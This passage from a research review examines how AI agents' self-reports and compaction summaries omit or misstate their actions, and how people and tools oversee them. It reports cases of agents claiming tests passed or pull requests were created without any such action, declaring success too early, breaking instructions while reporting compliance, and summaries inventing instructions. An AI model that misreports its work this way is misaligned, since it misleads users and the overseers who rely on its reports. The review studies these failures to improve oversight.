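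The strong diagnoses are evidence against the prediction that claims about outcomes are the least reliable. But finding the cause was the agent's main task here, and it had no work of its own to defend. The summaries also improved when the agent could examine more of the log. On a sample of 30 tasks, GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting scored 0.58 with at most five tool calls and 0.71 with up to 50. A summary may therefore omit an entry because the summarizer never saw it, not because it judged the entry unimportant.

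The absolute scores are uncertain because the judges never saw the logs. A person who had the logs ranked five of the models in the same order as the judges, but gave the best one, GPT-5.4, a much higher score on the same five tasks (0.95, compared with 0.63 from the judges). The person used a shorter and more lenient set of criteria, which probably explains some of the difference.

In *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries*, Nirujan, Patil and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.2 summarize 80 bug reports, in which people describe software faults, from Mozilla projects. Each summary had sections on how to reproduce the fault, what happened, and what should have happened. Three of the researchers labeled the content as supported, incomplete or fabricated, and found 47.9% of it incomplete and 12.3% fabricated.

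That ratio agrees with the document studies, but the setup favored omissions. The prompt told the model not to invent anything and limited each summary to 90 or 180 tokens, but it did not tell the model to include every important detail.

The same study trained small models to detect planted errors, using almost equal numbers of additions and removals. The best model correctly identified 95.4% of additions and 88.8% of changes to the order of steps, but only 38.3% of removals. This supports the prediction that checkers will miss omissions in technical material, even when trained to find them. It also suggests that ordering errors are fairly easy to find when the source is a clear sequence of steps.

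Pull requests, or proposed code changes, point the other way. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, classified 432 descriptions by coding agents that did not fully match the code:

| Main problem | Share of mismatched descriptions |
|---|---|
| Claims changes that the agent did not make | 45.4% |
| Omits significant changes | 22.0% |
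| Contains generic or placeholder text | 18.8% |

Part of this result may reflect how the researchers found the descriptions. A program selected many of them, giving the most weight to whether the code changes included the file types the description mentioned. This probably made false claims of changes easier to find than omissions. The most common problem also varied by agent. It was false claims of changes for GitHub Copilot (74.0% of its mismatches) and omitted changes for Cursor (52.8%) and Devin (41.0%).

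Some of the false claims may have been plans that an agent wrote in the description before doing the work and then never finished. This would fit the prediction about tentative results. Gong and colleagues do not report how many cases arose this way, but they advise reviewers to check that a pull request contains any changes at all and to watch for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

Comparing a description with the code also misses omitted facts that left no trace in the code. In the 60-step example, the comparison could reveal the configuration edit, the disabled test and the upgraded dependency, but not that the agent ran only one test file. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compared agents' reports with the runs behind them and found that omissions made up the largest part of the gap for every agent.

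The amount of work a summary covers probably matters too. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) finds that agents describe individual commits precisely but struggle to summarize a whole pull request, which is a larger set of changes. An agent's report on its own long session is closer to a pull request summary.

### Facts that the machine records

Coverage is easier to check for a summary of an agent log than for a summary of a document, because a program can list some of the log's important facts without a model. While a model or person must interpret a novel to list its important facts, software records an agent's commands, the files it edits and the exit codes that show whether commands succeeded.

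Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, used a program to analyze 64,380 coding runs. The program used 184 patterns to sort actions into six categories, such as exploring code, and searched the outputs for 15 kinds of error. Its classifications agreed closely with human labels on 500 steps, with a kappa above 0.85. But the logs came in so many formats that the researchers needed 45 parsers, and for one agent setup, the program could not classify 65% of the actions.

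In the 60-step example, a program could find evidence for seven of the eight facts, worth 14 of the 16 points:

- The edited file paths show the configuration edit and the three parser files.
- A marker that tells the test program to skip a test shows the disabled one.
- The commands show the dependency upgrade, the test file that the agent ran and the deletion of temporary files.
- The error outputs show the failed attempts.

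Only the claim that the agent fixed the parser requires more judgment, because someone must decide whether reading one invoice correctly is enough.

This should make important omissions easier to find than in clinical notes, but it doesn't help grade the facts by importance, which took the most resources in the clinical pipeline. A program can detect that the agent edited the deployment configuration, but someone must connect the edit with the user's instruction to see why it matters.

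Counting errors can't replace that judgment. Ma and colleagues compared the error rates of successful and unsuccessful runs for each agent setup. Successful runs tended to have lower error rates in 47 setups and higher ones in 48. An agent that encounters many errors may be stuck, or it may be testing its work thoroughly. This is a good reason to give the failed attempts in the example little weight unless they affect the final result.

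Machine records can also be misleading. An agent can change a file by running a script, without calling its editing tool. A chain of commands can return a success code even though its tests failed, if the last command succeeded. *IdeaTrail* reports that 723 of its logs reuse an identification number for different tool calls. A program that assumes each number is unique can silently attach an output to the wrong call, which would put a false fact in the fact list.

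A record of actions also gives little information about what the agent should have done but didn't. The log shows that the agent ran one test file, but the program must also check the project itself to detect that the agent skipped 13 others.

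## What agents' reports to their users leave out

In a study of more than 5,000 coding sessions, the average self-report mentioned about one in eleven of the agent's actions. Most of the missing actions were probably routine, and no study has measured how often a report omits something its user needed. There is clearer evidence that agents report unfinished or untested work as complete, and that people can miss errors even when they have the log.

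### How much of the log a report mentions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' reports with logs in the 5,851 coding sessions described earlier, most of which used Claude Code. They treated the agent's last message in each session as its self-report. A model divided the reports into claims, and the researchers matched each claim to the action it referred to. They used simple rules for claims that named a file or command, and a model for most of the others.

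Their omission measure is the share of logged actions that no claim refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to / all actions)

Across the 5,115 sessions with both a usable report and a log, mean omission was 0.906.

The researchers also measured recoverability, which is how much of the log a reader could rebuild from the report alone. A model read only the report and listed the actions that the report implied, sorted into six types such as reading files, editing them and running commands. The researchers then compared the number of actions of each type with the number in the log. The mean F1 score was 0.202, where 1 would be a perfect match.

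Both figures mostly show that reports are much shorter than logs. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report had four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so four claims about 59 actions can't bring omission below 55/59, or 0.93. Recoverability is low for the same reason. If the model correctly listed four actions and no others, its F1 score would be:

2 × 4 / (4 + 59) = 0.13

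The actual median was 0.14.

The study also compares the last message with every action in the session, although that message may cover only the user's latest request. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of five user messages per Claude Code session in a collection that includes the same corpus. A developer may have read about earlier work in previous messages, but that comparison would still count the work as omitted.

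The omission rate in agents' reports was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions. A report that mentions few actions is therefore only weak evidence that the work needs correction.

These figures can't test the prediction that reports drop one-off events, because the measure counts deleting a folder the same as opening a file. They also don't show where in the log the unreported actions fell, so the prediction about middle steps remains untested.

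### What a weighted measure would need

In the earlier 60-step example, the agent's report made four claims and had a weighted coverage of 25%. Suppose the agent had instead written: "I fixed the parser, edited the deployment configuration, disabled a failing test and ran one of the 14 test files." This report also makes four claims that can each match one action, so both reports have an omission score of 56/60 (0.93). But the new report's weighted coverage is 11/16 (69%), because it includes the three facts that could reverse the engineer's decision.

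To detect that difference in real sessions, a study would need:

- A list of the facts that affect the user's decision, drawn from the log, the user's instructions and the project itself. The list should include what the agent failed to do, such as running the other 13 test files, which a count of logged actions misses.
- Weights chosen before anyone reads the report.
- A rule that lets one claim cover several actions, so that "I changed three parser files" accounts for every edit to those files.
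- All the messages the user received, not only the last one.
- A checker whose verdicts agree with those of people who have read the log.

A study could do a partial test with much less work by counting how many of the corpus's 1,148 apparently irreversible commands the agents reported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't give that figure.

*Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring important omissions. In this study, a model checks a report against the agent's working context, including its tool calls and their outputs, and lists the report's factual errors and the key results it leaves out. The check ignores routine actions, but the model decides which results are key, and the study adds errors and omissions together instead of scoring coverage.

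### Reports that users cannot interpret

A report can include a fact but express it in terms the user doesn't understand. Jiang and colleagues mainly studied this problem. Eight recent models wrote 480 reports while working on two research projects and two business projects for a scripted user. In one report, the agent wrote that a setting called "reader_size: 70B" had no effect and cited two papers as "R07" and "R09", though the user had never seen any of these labels.

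To find such problems, the researchers used a second model that had access only to what the user had seen. It listed the questions a user would need answered to understand the report, then looked for a passage that answered each one. A report failed if it left any question unanswered, didn't address the request, or was in the wrong language.

By this standard, 54% of the reports failed. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 30% failing, and Claude Opus 5 did worst, with 82%. The failure rate was 70% after three or more rounds of tool use and 40% after one or two, so users are least likely to understand the reports that cover the most work.

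The model's verdicts matched the majority view of five human annotators 82% of the time. The model may have missed some problems, because the annotators failed 26% of the reports in which it found no unanswered question.

These failures make coverage harder to measure. A checker with access to the log can use it to identify "R07" and could mark the finding as present, even though the user can't tell which paper "R07" is. The checker should therefore count a fact as stated only if someone who hasn't seen the log could understand it.

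When the researchers told agents specifically what the report had to contain, the failure rate fell from 52% to 43%, and the reports had fewer errors and omissions. Telling the agents about their reader without giving them those requirements did not help.

### Outcomes without the actions behind them

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also checked a sample of claims by hand. The table shows some of them with what the logs contained.

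| Claim in the report | What the log shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | The agent read files and searched the text of the tests, but never ran them | Unsupported |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | It edited three files and checked their status, but did not push them | Unsupported |
| "Created PR #117." | It inspected an automated test run and read configuration files, but did not create a pull request | Unsupported |
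| "Posted PR review comment on PR #22." | It ran one command that posted the comment | Supported |

Most of the unsupported claims described an outcome when the log showed no action that could have produced or confirmed it. Others gave a number the log didn't support, such as "added 62 new tests" when the log showed only a handful of edits. Some of these claims could still be true, for example if a developer ran the tests in another window. But users can't tell from the reports which results the agent observed and which it assumed.

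These cases fit the prediction that claims about outcomes are the least reliable, but they don't show how often such claims are wrong. The model that judged the claims rejected 35.3% of them, and the study rightly draws no conclusion from that figure. The model accepted many claims that people found unsupported, and its agreement with them was low (kappa 0.185). The human verdicts can't provide an overall error rate either, because the sample included only claims that the matching rules could not settle.

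### Drift toward the plan

Many agents state a plan before they act, so a report may resemble the plan more than the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested this by converting the plan, log and report into sequences of action types. They then calculated two scores:

- Divergence is the share of planned steps that don't appear in the log in the planned order.
- The repair index is the share of the report that matches the plan in order, minus the share that matches the log in order. A positive score means that the report is closer to the plan.

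Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It actually reads the file and edits it twice, then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Divergence is 1/3 because one of the three planned steps is missing. Both reported actions match the plan, but only one matches the log, so the repair index is:

2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5

On average, agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps. Among the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the median repair index was zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. But the index rose as agents diverged further from their plans (correlation 0.55). Reports tended to be closer to the log when agents followed their plans exactly, and closer to the plan when agents departed furthest from it.

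Part of this relationship may come from errors in how the study's program labels actions. If an agent edits a file by running a script, the program could label the action as running a command, while the plan and the report both describe an edit. Divergence and the repair index would then both rise even though the agent did what it planned and reported it correctly. Accounting for the lengths of the plan, log and report hardly changed the relationship, but that doesn't rule out labeling errors.

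The result is consistent with the prediction that summaries report plans as completed work, but it is not direct proof, because the scores compare only the types and order of actions. They don't show whether an agent claimed to have completed a particular step it had abandoned.

### What developers object to

Tang and colleagues looked for false reports by finding places where developers corrected an agent or objected to its work. They used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 projects, and it identified 16,118 episodes in which the agent had departed from what the developer asked for or intended. Two experts reviewed a sample of 200 of these episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

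Agents misreported the status of their own work in 22.58% of the episodes. Typically, an agent claimed success too early, for example by saying that an upload or a set of tests had succeeded when the next exchange showed that it had not. In more than a quarter of these cases, the agent also broke an explicit instruction, often while reporting that it had met the developer's condition.

This is the strongest evidence for the prediction that reports present partial or tentative results as complete. It comes from real work, and the developers usually had the project in front of them. However, the figure is a share of the problems developers objected to, not of sessions or reports, so it doesn't measure how often a typical report is false.

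The same method is poorly suited to finding omissions. Developers can object to "the upload succeeded" when they see that the file is missing, but they are unlikely to object that a report left out a fact they don't know about. If a developer discovers an unreported change to a forbidden file, the study would probably record it as a broken instruction, which was the most common problem, at 38.33% of episodes.

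Problems became less frequent per user message between February 2025 and April 2026, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. That growth may partly reflect the later data's larger share of command-line sessions, where misreporting was more common (26.66% of episodes) than in code editors (20.36%). The increase was not statistically significant within either group.

### What readers miss

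Neither a person nor a model can detect a mistake by reading only the report if the mistake leaves the report unchanged. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, demonstrated this with a simulated customer support desk. He inserted mistakes into correct runs, including four types that did not affect the final reply. A model that received only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type, but it flagged the corresponding correct runs equally often because their text was identical.

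When instructed to check each step, the same model flagged every run with one of these four types of mistake and none of 100 sound runs. That is much better than the prediction about model judges would suggest. But the judge only had to find errors in the run itself, which is simpler than finding omissions in a report, and a simulated support desk is much more orderly than a real coding project.

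In practice, people don't read every step an agent takes. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, these developers relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full reviews. Twelve of the developers worked at one company, and they mostly gave agents small tasks, which are easier to review in full than a long run.

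Even people who are trying to find errors can miss them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people used an agent that controls a web browser and displays its steps with summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. In another task, the agent logged that it had added three items to a shopping cart. The participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

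The researchers then tried several ways of condensing the log with 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study. Participants did worst with a flowchart of the agent's steps, rejecting only 39% of wrong answers. With a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they rejected 65%. The tasks differed between designs, so the comparison is rough. Participants' comments suggest that they often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's overall process seemed reasonable, which may explain the difference.

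A final experiment with 12 new participants compared the standard display with an improved version of the checklist, whose items linked to the relevant parts of the log.

| | Standard display | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average time to correctly reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

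The checklist saved time but made little difference to accuracy. It raised confidence most clearly among people who had missed an error. With so few participants, all these estimates are uncertain, and this increase could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

The checklist may have contributed to the problem. The researchers prepared it by hand from the agent's account, so it showed a green check mark for any requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met. A checklist for reviewing an agent's work should therefore mark an item complete only if a tool output or the finished work confirms it.

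### Decisions buried in the log

Readers may also overlook decisions that the log does record. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who used agents for research, sometimes in runs of more than 19 hours. All had difficulty working out what the agent had decided and why. One found by accident that an experiment had a sampling limit of 20 instead of 2,000. Another discovered that one incorrect condition in the code had invalidated an entire experiment, but only because an expert found the result suspicious.

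Suh and colleagues built a tool, also called Atlas, that displays a run as a branching tree. It shows the directions the agent pursued, postponed or rejected, and links each decision to the papers, experiments and findings involved. In a test, 14 researchers each reviewed one run in Atlas and another in a standard workspace with a chat log and file viewer. The runs took 84 minutes on average and typically included about 22 postponed options and six rejected ones.

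The standard log contained these options too, but participants often failed to find them. They gave Atlas a median rating of 6.0 for making decisions clear and the standard workspace 3.8, and all 14 preferred Atlas for this purpose. Eight of these researchers treated the abandoned directions as ideas for further work, whereas the engineer in the 60-step example had little reason to care about failed attempts.

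Six participants then used Atlas for about a week in their own research. One had understood from the agent's chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. This kind of error is expected when an agent confuses a failed attempt with the final result in its summary, although a single case can't show how common it is.

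The study measured participants' own ratings, not their accuracy, so it doesn't show whether Atlas helps people find more errors. This matters because the checklist tested by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues increased confidence without clearly improving accuracy.

### Reports written by a separate model

Another model can write the report to avoid relying on the agent's account of itself. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, a second model's rewrites lowered the share of unusable reports from 52% to 36%, and human annotators who didn't know which versions were rewrites confirmed the improvement. Rewriting makes a report easier to understand, but a model that works only from the original report can't restore a fact that the agent left out.

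Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, describe a system that works from the log instead. It operates in four stages:

1. Divide the user's goal into requirements that a checker can assess separately.
2. At each step, record whether the agent acts as if it has met each requirement.
3. Record whether the log contains evidence that the agent has met it, with a pointer to the relevant entry. Evidence from tool outputs is kept separate from the agent's own notes and tool inputs.
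4. Flag any mismatch between the agent's behavior and the evidence, then write an explanation from the resulting record.

In the 60-step example, the system could flag the claim that all tests pass, because the agent finished as if this were true after running only one of the 14 test files. When the researchers simply prompted a model to write structured reports from the log, the reports were much less faithful. Human and model judges also rated the system's explanations as more faithful and more complete than those from a direct prompt.

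The system treats a requirement as supported even when the only evidence is the agent's own notes, although it labels such cases separately. An unplanned change that affects none of the requirements, such as the library upgrade in the example, would appear among the recorded steps but might not trigger a warning. The researchers compared the system's explanations with those from a directly prompted model, not with agents' self-reports, so it is unclear whether a separate model leaves out less than the agent itself.

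## What is lost when an agent summarizes its own history

Compaction can make an agent fail tasks that it otherwise completes reliably. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 200 tasks that agents had solved in all three attempts. When a model cut the agents' history to about 10% of its length partway through, they completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best of twelve summarizing models. The benchmark's strict limits explain part of the drop, but other studies also find that agents repeat finished work after compaction or carry out instructions that the summarizing model invented.

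### How compaction works

Most systems follow roughly the same steps:

1. The agent works until its history reaches a set length.
2. The software sends the older history to a model, along with any earlier summary. This is often the same model that runs the agent.
3. The model writes a new summary.
4. The software replaces the older history with the summary. It usually keeps the user's task and the latest step word for word.
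5. The agent continues until its history reaches the limit again, and the summary then becomes part of the input for the next one.

Agents often compact their history long before they fill their context window. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic recommends compacting at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work. One reason is that models become less accurate as their input grows, even when it contains all the information they need.

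Compaction is a good test of log summaries because the agent has to use the summary. Most other tests require someone to decide which source facts the reader needed. After compaction, an agent that lacks an important fact is likely to fail or waste steps, and researchers can measure both without a human-written reference. The test is less sensitive to losses the agent can repair, since it may look up a missing fact again and still finish the task.

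### Two hundred interrupted tasks

*CompAct-Bench* consists of 79 web searches for obscure facts, 96 software repairs and 25 office-style tasks that involve files and tools. Claude Opus 4.8 carried out the searches and repairs, and GPT-5.5 Codex the office tasks. The test works as follows:

1. The agent attempts a task three times. The researchers keep the task only if all three attempts succeed.
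2. They cut one successful run after 25%, 50% or 75% of its actions.
3. The model under test summarizes the history before the cut. The software asks for revisions until the summary is close to 10% of the original length, or until it has called the model 30 times.
4. The software restores the agent's files to their state at the cut.
5. The agent continues from the task and the summary, with only as many actions as the original run had left. If that run took 30 actions and the cut came after 22, the agent gets eight.

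The table gives the share of tasks completed with some of the twelve summarizing models.

| Summarizing model | Search | Coding | Office tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.0% | 81.2% | 40.0% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0% | 75.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 50.6% | 79.2% | 32.0% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.9% | 76.0% | 20.0% | 59.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 31.6% | 67.7% | 8.0% | 46.0% |

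The benchmark distinguishes the best models from the worst, but not models ranked close together. Claude Opus 5's overall score has a 95% confidence interval of 62.0% to 74.5%, which overlaps heavily with Gemini 3.8 Flash's. The office results are especially uncertain because they come from only 25 tasks.

The paper describes each score as an average over three continuations from the same summary. But for 11 of the 12 models, every published score corresponds to a whole number of tasks, which would be very unlikely if the three continuations sometimes disagreed. The scores may therefore reflect only one result per summary.

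### Search results disappear, but edited files remain

Search tasks became harder and coding tasks easier the later the cut came. To find out why, the researchers also had the agent continue without any history or summary. The table shows the share of tasks completed, and the rows with a summary are averages over the twelve models.

| What the agent had | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
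| Search, no summary | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Search, with summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |
| Coding, original files, no summary | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| Coding, files as they were at the cut, no summary | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Coding, files as they were at the cut, with summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |

A search agent's findings exist only in its history, so only the summary can pass them on, while a coding agent's edits stay in the files. The coding agent completed 86.9% of tasks when it had edited at least one file before its history was cut, and 53.0% when it had not.

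A coding agent can still lose findings that it hasn't saved. In one repair, the agent had diagnosed the fault and found a function that would help fix it, but had not yet changed any files. Eight of the twelve summaries named the function, and four of those eight led to a successful repair. None of the four summaries that omitted the function led to one. After one of these omissions, the agent used several of its eight remaining actions to find and reread the function.

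The search summaries raised success by 26 to 27 percentage points at every cut. The agent's ability to recover without a summary fell at later cuts, probably because it had fewer actions left. With a complete summary, success should have risen at later cuts, because less work remained.

Longer histories did not lead to more failures within any of the three kinds of task. But the summaries in this test grew in proportion to the history, so the result doesn't show that a summary of fixed length can cover a long log as well as a short one.

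### How the limits affect the result

The action limit makes the loss look larger than it would be in ordinary use. More than 90% of failed continuations used up all their actions. The limit is strict even for an agent working without a summary. With the original files and about three-quarters as many actions as the successful run used, the agent solved only 48.5% of tasks that it had previously solved in all three attempts (the first coding figure in the table).

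The study also did not run the agent from the cut with its full history and the same limit for comparison. Some of these runs would probably have failed too, because a second attempt can take a longer route than the first. The test itself therefore accounts for part of the 43-point drop from perfect success.

Ten percent is also a severe target for short histories. At the earliest coding cut, the history averaged about 2,300 tokens, which left roughly 230 for the summary. A real system would not need to compact such a short history.

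### Six kinds of error

The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to compare the summaries with the histories. Before seeing a summary, the model listed the information an agent would need to continue, an average of 27.9 items per task. It then classified 69.1% of these items as preserved in the summaries, 25.3% as omitted and 5.6% as distorted.

Serious problems also received one or more of six labels. The table shows how often each label appeared in failed continuations. An early failure is one that ended before the agent ran out of actions, usually with a wrong answer.

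| Error in the summary | Meaning | Early failures | Ran out of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical omission | An important fact or identifier is missing | 47.8% | 48.8% |
| Factual distortion | A statement contradicts the history | 40.3% | 35.2% |
| Premature commitment | An open possibility becomes a conclusion | 56.7% | 46.0% |
| Lost resolution | A settled question is missing or open again | 0.0% | 3.6% |
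| Progress or state loss | The summary is wrong about what is done or pending | 55.2% | 44.6% |
| Constraint or goal distortion | A target or restriction changes or disappears | 25.4% | 24.3% |
| Any of the six | | 92.5% | 85.8% |

Premature commitment and lost progress appear more often in early failures. But the percentages are consistent with there being only 67 early failures, so gaps of about ten points could be due to chance. The paper doesn't report the same figures for successful continuations. Since the average summary omitted or distorted almost a third of the listed items, many successful agents probably had flawed summaries too.

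GPT-5.6 Sol also classified what the agent did next, without seeing the summary or its labels. Agents repeated completed work 18.2 percentage points more often when the summary had a critical omission than when it did not, and 13.8 points more often when it had lost information about progress or state. They were 10.5 points more likely to act on something they had not confirmed when the summary had distorted a constraint or goal, and 7.3 points more likely when it had distorted a fact.

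These labels deserve some caution. A program checked that every quoted passage appeared in the source, and the researchers reviewed some of the labels by hand but don't report how many or how often they agreed. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the twelve summarizing models, although it was not told which model had written each summary.

### A fact can survive while its status changes

An omission can be hard to avoid when the material reasonably looks worthless at the time. In one search task, agents had to name a yacht that a seabird attacked off New Zealand. The correct name, "Seeker 1", appeared twice in their search results, surrounded by spam that gave a different name. Nine of the twelve summaries left out "Seeker 1", and the other three mentioned it only as part of the spam. None of the agents searched for it, and all of them ran out of actions.

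In another task, the missing information was a decision. The agent needed a medical article with seven authors. It found one that matched a rare clue, saw that it had eight authors, and started looking for another. All twelve summaries mentioned the eight authors, but they treated the fact differently:

- Three recorded that the article was wrong or that the agent had set it aside, and one simply listed the mismatch. All four led to the correct answer, in one case after only four actions.
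- Eight left open whether the article might still be right. Three led to the correct answer, after at least 22 actions, and five used up all 39 actions.

A checklist would miss this difference unless it listed the agent's rejection of the article as a source fact.

Summaries can also overstate how certain a finding was. In a search for a school, one candidate fitted some clues but conflicted with others. One summary listed it under the heading "Answer Identified", and the agent submitted the wrong answer two actions later. Only two of the twelve summaries led to the right school. Both had kept several possibilities open, though one of the agents found the school on a web page that reproduced the benchmark question.

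### Instructions that the summarizer wrote

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, found that many entries in compaction summaries have no source in what the agent observed. They studied OpenClaw, an open-source agent program whose summaries have five sections. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the summaries and attempted each of 90 tasks three times in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications.

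A decision model called Jev then estimated whether each entry contained information from a tool output or an earlier summary.

| Section of the summary | Entries | No source found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9% |

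The pattern is partly a result of how compaction prompts are written. Min and Chen collected 29 of these prompts from different agent systems, and 21 contain a request for decisions or next steps. A model can copy an identifier from the log, but it often has to work out the next step.

An entry without a source can still be correct. In a sample of 300 decisions and to-dos, 90.6% of unsupported entries were correct, compared with 92.2% of supported ones. The judge did not count the user's task as a source, so even an accurate restatement of the request could fail the test. In the same sample, the judge recognized only 64.2% of the entries that did have a source, so the percentages in the table are upper limits.

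But the wrong entries can cause runs to fail. Min and Chen excluded nine of 44 failed runs because the benchmark's own solution was faulty. In 29 of the other 35, the agent caused the failure by acting on a specific summary entry. Tool outputs did not support 22 of these entries, contradicted three and supported four.

In 15 of the runs, the summary changed the meaning of the task. One user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary reduced this to sending the list of movies, and the agent sent every title in a note, including ones the friend had not asked for. In five other runs, the summary added an instruction to report a result that the user had not requested.

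The 35 runs came from only ten scenarios, and nine of the runs came from a single scenario. When each pattern is counted once per scenario, 15 of 19 cases followed a summary entry. Language models traced the failures, although two independent rounds agreed on which ones followed an entry. Min and Chen don't report how often successful runs also carried out unsupported entries, so the results don't show how much such an entry raises the risk of failure.

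Only 20.5% of the unsupported decisions and to-dos in one summary were still there in the next, but each new summary contained about four, so a check has to run after every compaction.

### Deleting entries without a source

Min and Chen's remedy is to remove unsupported entries before the agent sees them:

1. Split the summary into entries.
2. Search the tool outputs for passages related to each entry.
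3. Have Jev estimate the probability that the entry contains information from those outputs or the previous summary.
4. Delete the entry if the probability is below 50%, and leave the others unchanged.

They tested this on new AppWorld tasks and on OfficeBench, which covers documents, spreadsheets and email. The table shows the share of tasks the agent solved in all three runs.

| Condition | AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 |
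|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 78.6% | 73.8% | 75.8% | 72.6% |
| Summary | 64.3% | 55.4% | 68.4% | 74.7% |
| Summary after deletions | 73.2% | 62.5% | 73.7% | 76.8% |

Deleting 13% to 21% of the entries improved reliability in every setting and cost less than a fifth of a cent per task. The smallest gain, 2.1 points, amounts to only two of the 95 OfficeBench tasks. In that setting, average success over the three runs fell by one point.

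Deletion can raise precision but not coverage, as in the 60-step example, because it can't restore what the summarizer left out. It can also lower coverage, as it did when the method removed a correct note that only newly registered people should receive a text message. GPT-5.6 Luna worked out the restriction from the original task, but MiniMax-M3 did not and failed two of three runs.

The method is reasonably safe here because the user's single instruction always stays in the agent's context. Min and Chen did not test longer conversations, where the summary may be the only record of the user's earlier messages.

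### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

*Slipstream* offers a way to find omissions before they cause harm. The agent keeps working from its full history while a second process writes the summary. The agent usually takes another two to four steps before the summary is ready. A model judge then checks whether the summary contains the facts those steps relied on and supports the same plan. If not, the system repairs the summary using the full history.

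This removes some of the need to decide what matters, because the agent evidently needed any fact it has just used. Unlike deletion, the repair can also restore missing content.

In one coding task, the user wanted calls to a function removed from one file but kept in another. In the summary, this became an instruction to remove the function everywhere. With the full history, the agent would next have left the second file alone and started testing, so a judge could have seen that this plan differed from the one based on the summary.

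In tests with two fairly small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Seed-OSS-36B, the system raised success over ordinary compaction by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points on coding tasks and by 1.3 to 4.6 points on web searches. Writing summaries in the background without checking them barely changed accuracy, so the gains came from the check. The judge rejected only 1.0% to 8.5% of summaries.

The main weakness is that the judge sees only a few steps. In the study, 88% of errors in coding tasks first appeared within three steps, and all errors in web searches first appeared within two. But a user's restriction may not matter until much later, in which case the next few steps would not reveal that it was missing.

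About 90% of the failures in *Slipstream* were omissions, while most of the failures Min and Chen traced came from something in the summary. The tasks may explain much of the difference. An AppWorld agent can retrieve lost information from the simulated applications, so omissions do less harm there. It is also easier to trace an action to an entry in the summary than to a fact the summary omitted.

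### When the lost information is still available

Retrieving lost information doesn't solve every problem. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) restored AppWorld runs to the same state at 590 points where compaction had occurred, then let the agent take up to five more actions with either its recent history intact or the summary. With the summary, the agent's first action failed or was blocked in about 11 more cases per 100. From the second action onward, it repeated noticeably more of its earlier tool calls.

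Agents working from summaries were also worse at recognizing when they had finished. The researchers took the last decision of completed runs and sampled the agent's next action ten times under each condition. With a limit of about 2,000 tokens, the agent stopped in 44.6% of samples when it had a summary, 66.6% when it had the full history, and 77.2% when the software had discarded the oldest steps.

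Over whole tasks, discarding old steps also worked about as well as summarizing them, except at the tightest limit, where agents solved 72.8% of the tasks with summaries and 42.2% without. Min and colleagues suggest that the exact sequence of recent actions and results helps an agent keep track of where it is in a task, and that a general account of progress does not. They acknowledge that their experiments can't fully separate this effect from that of missing or distorted information.

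The list of facts that a compaction summary is checked for should include which steps the agent has completed, which remain, and whether the task is already finished.

### When compaction does little harm

Compaction does not always hurt performance. MiniMax-M3 did slightly better on OfficeBench with summaries than with its full history. In the *Slipstream* tests, Qwen3.5-9B solved more coding tasks when ordinary compaction began at 4,000 tokens than at 8,000 (23.4% compared with 20.4%), although the larger Seed-OSS-36B solved fewer (29.6% compared with 38.0%). Some weaker models also benefited in the patient-record tests described earlier.

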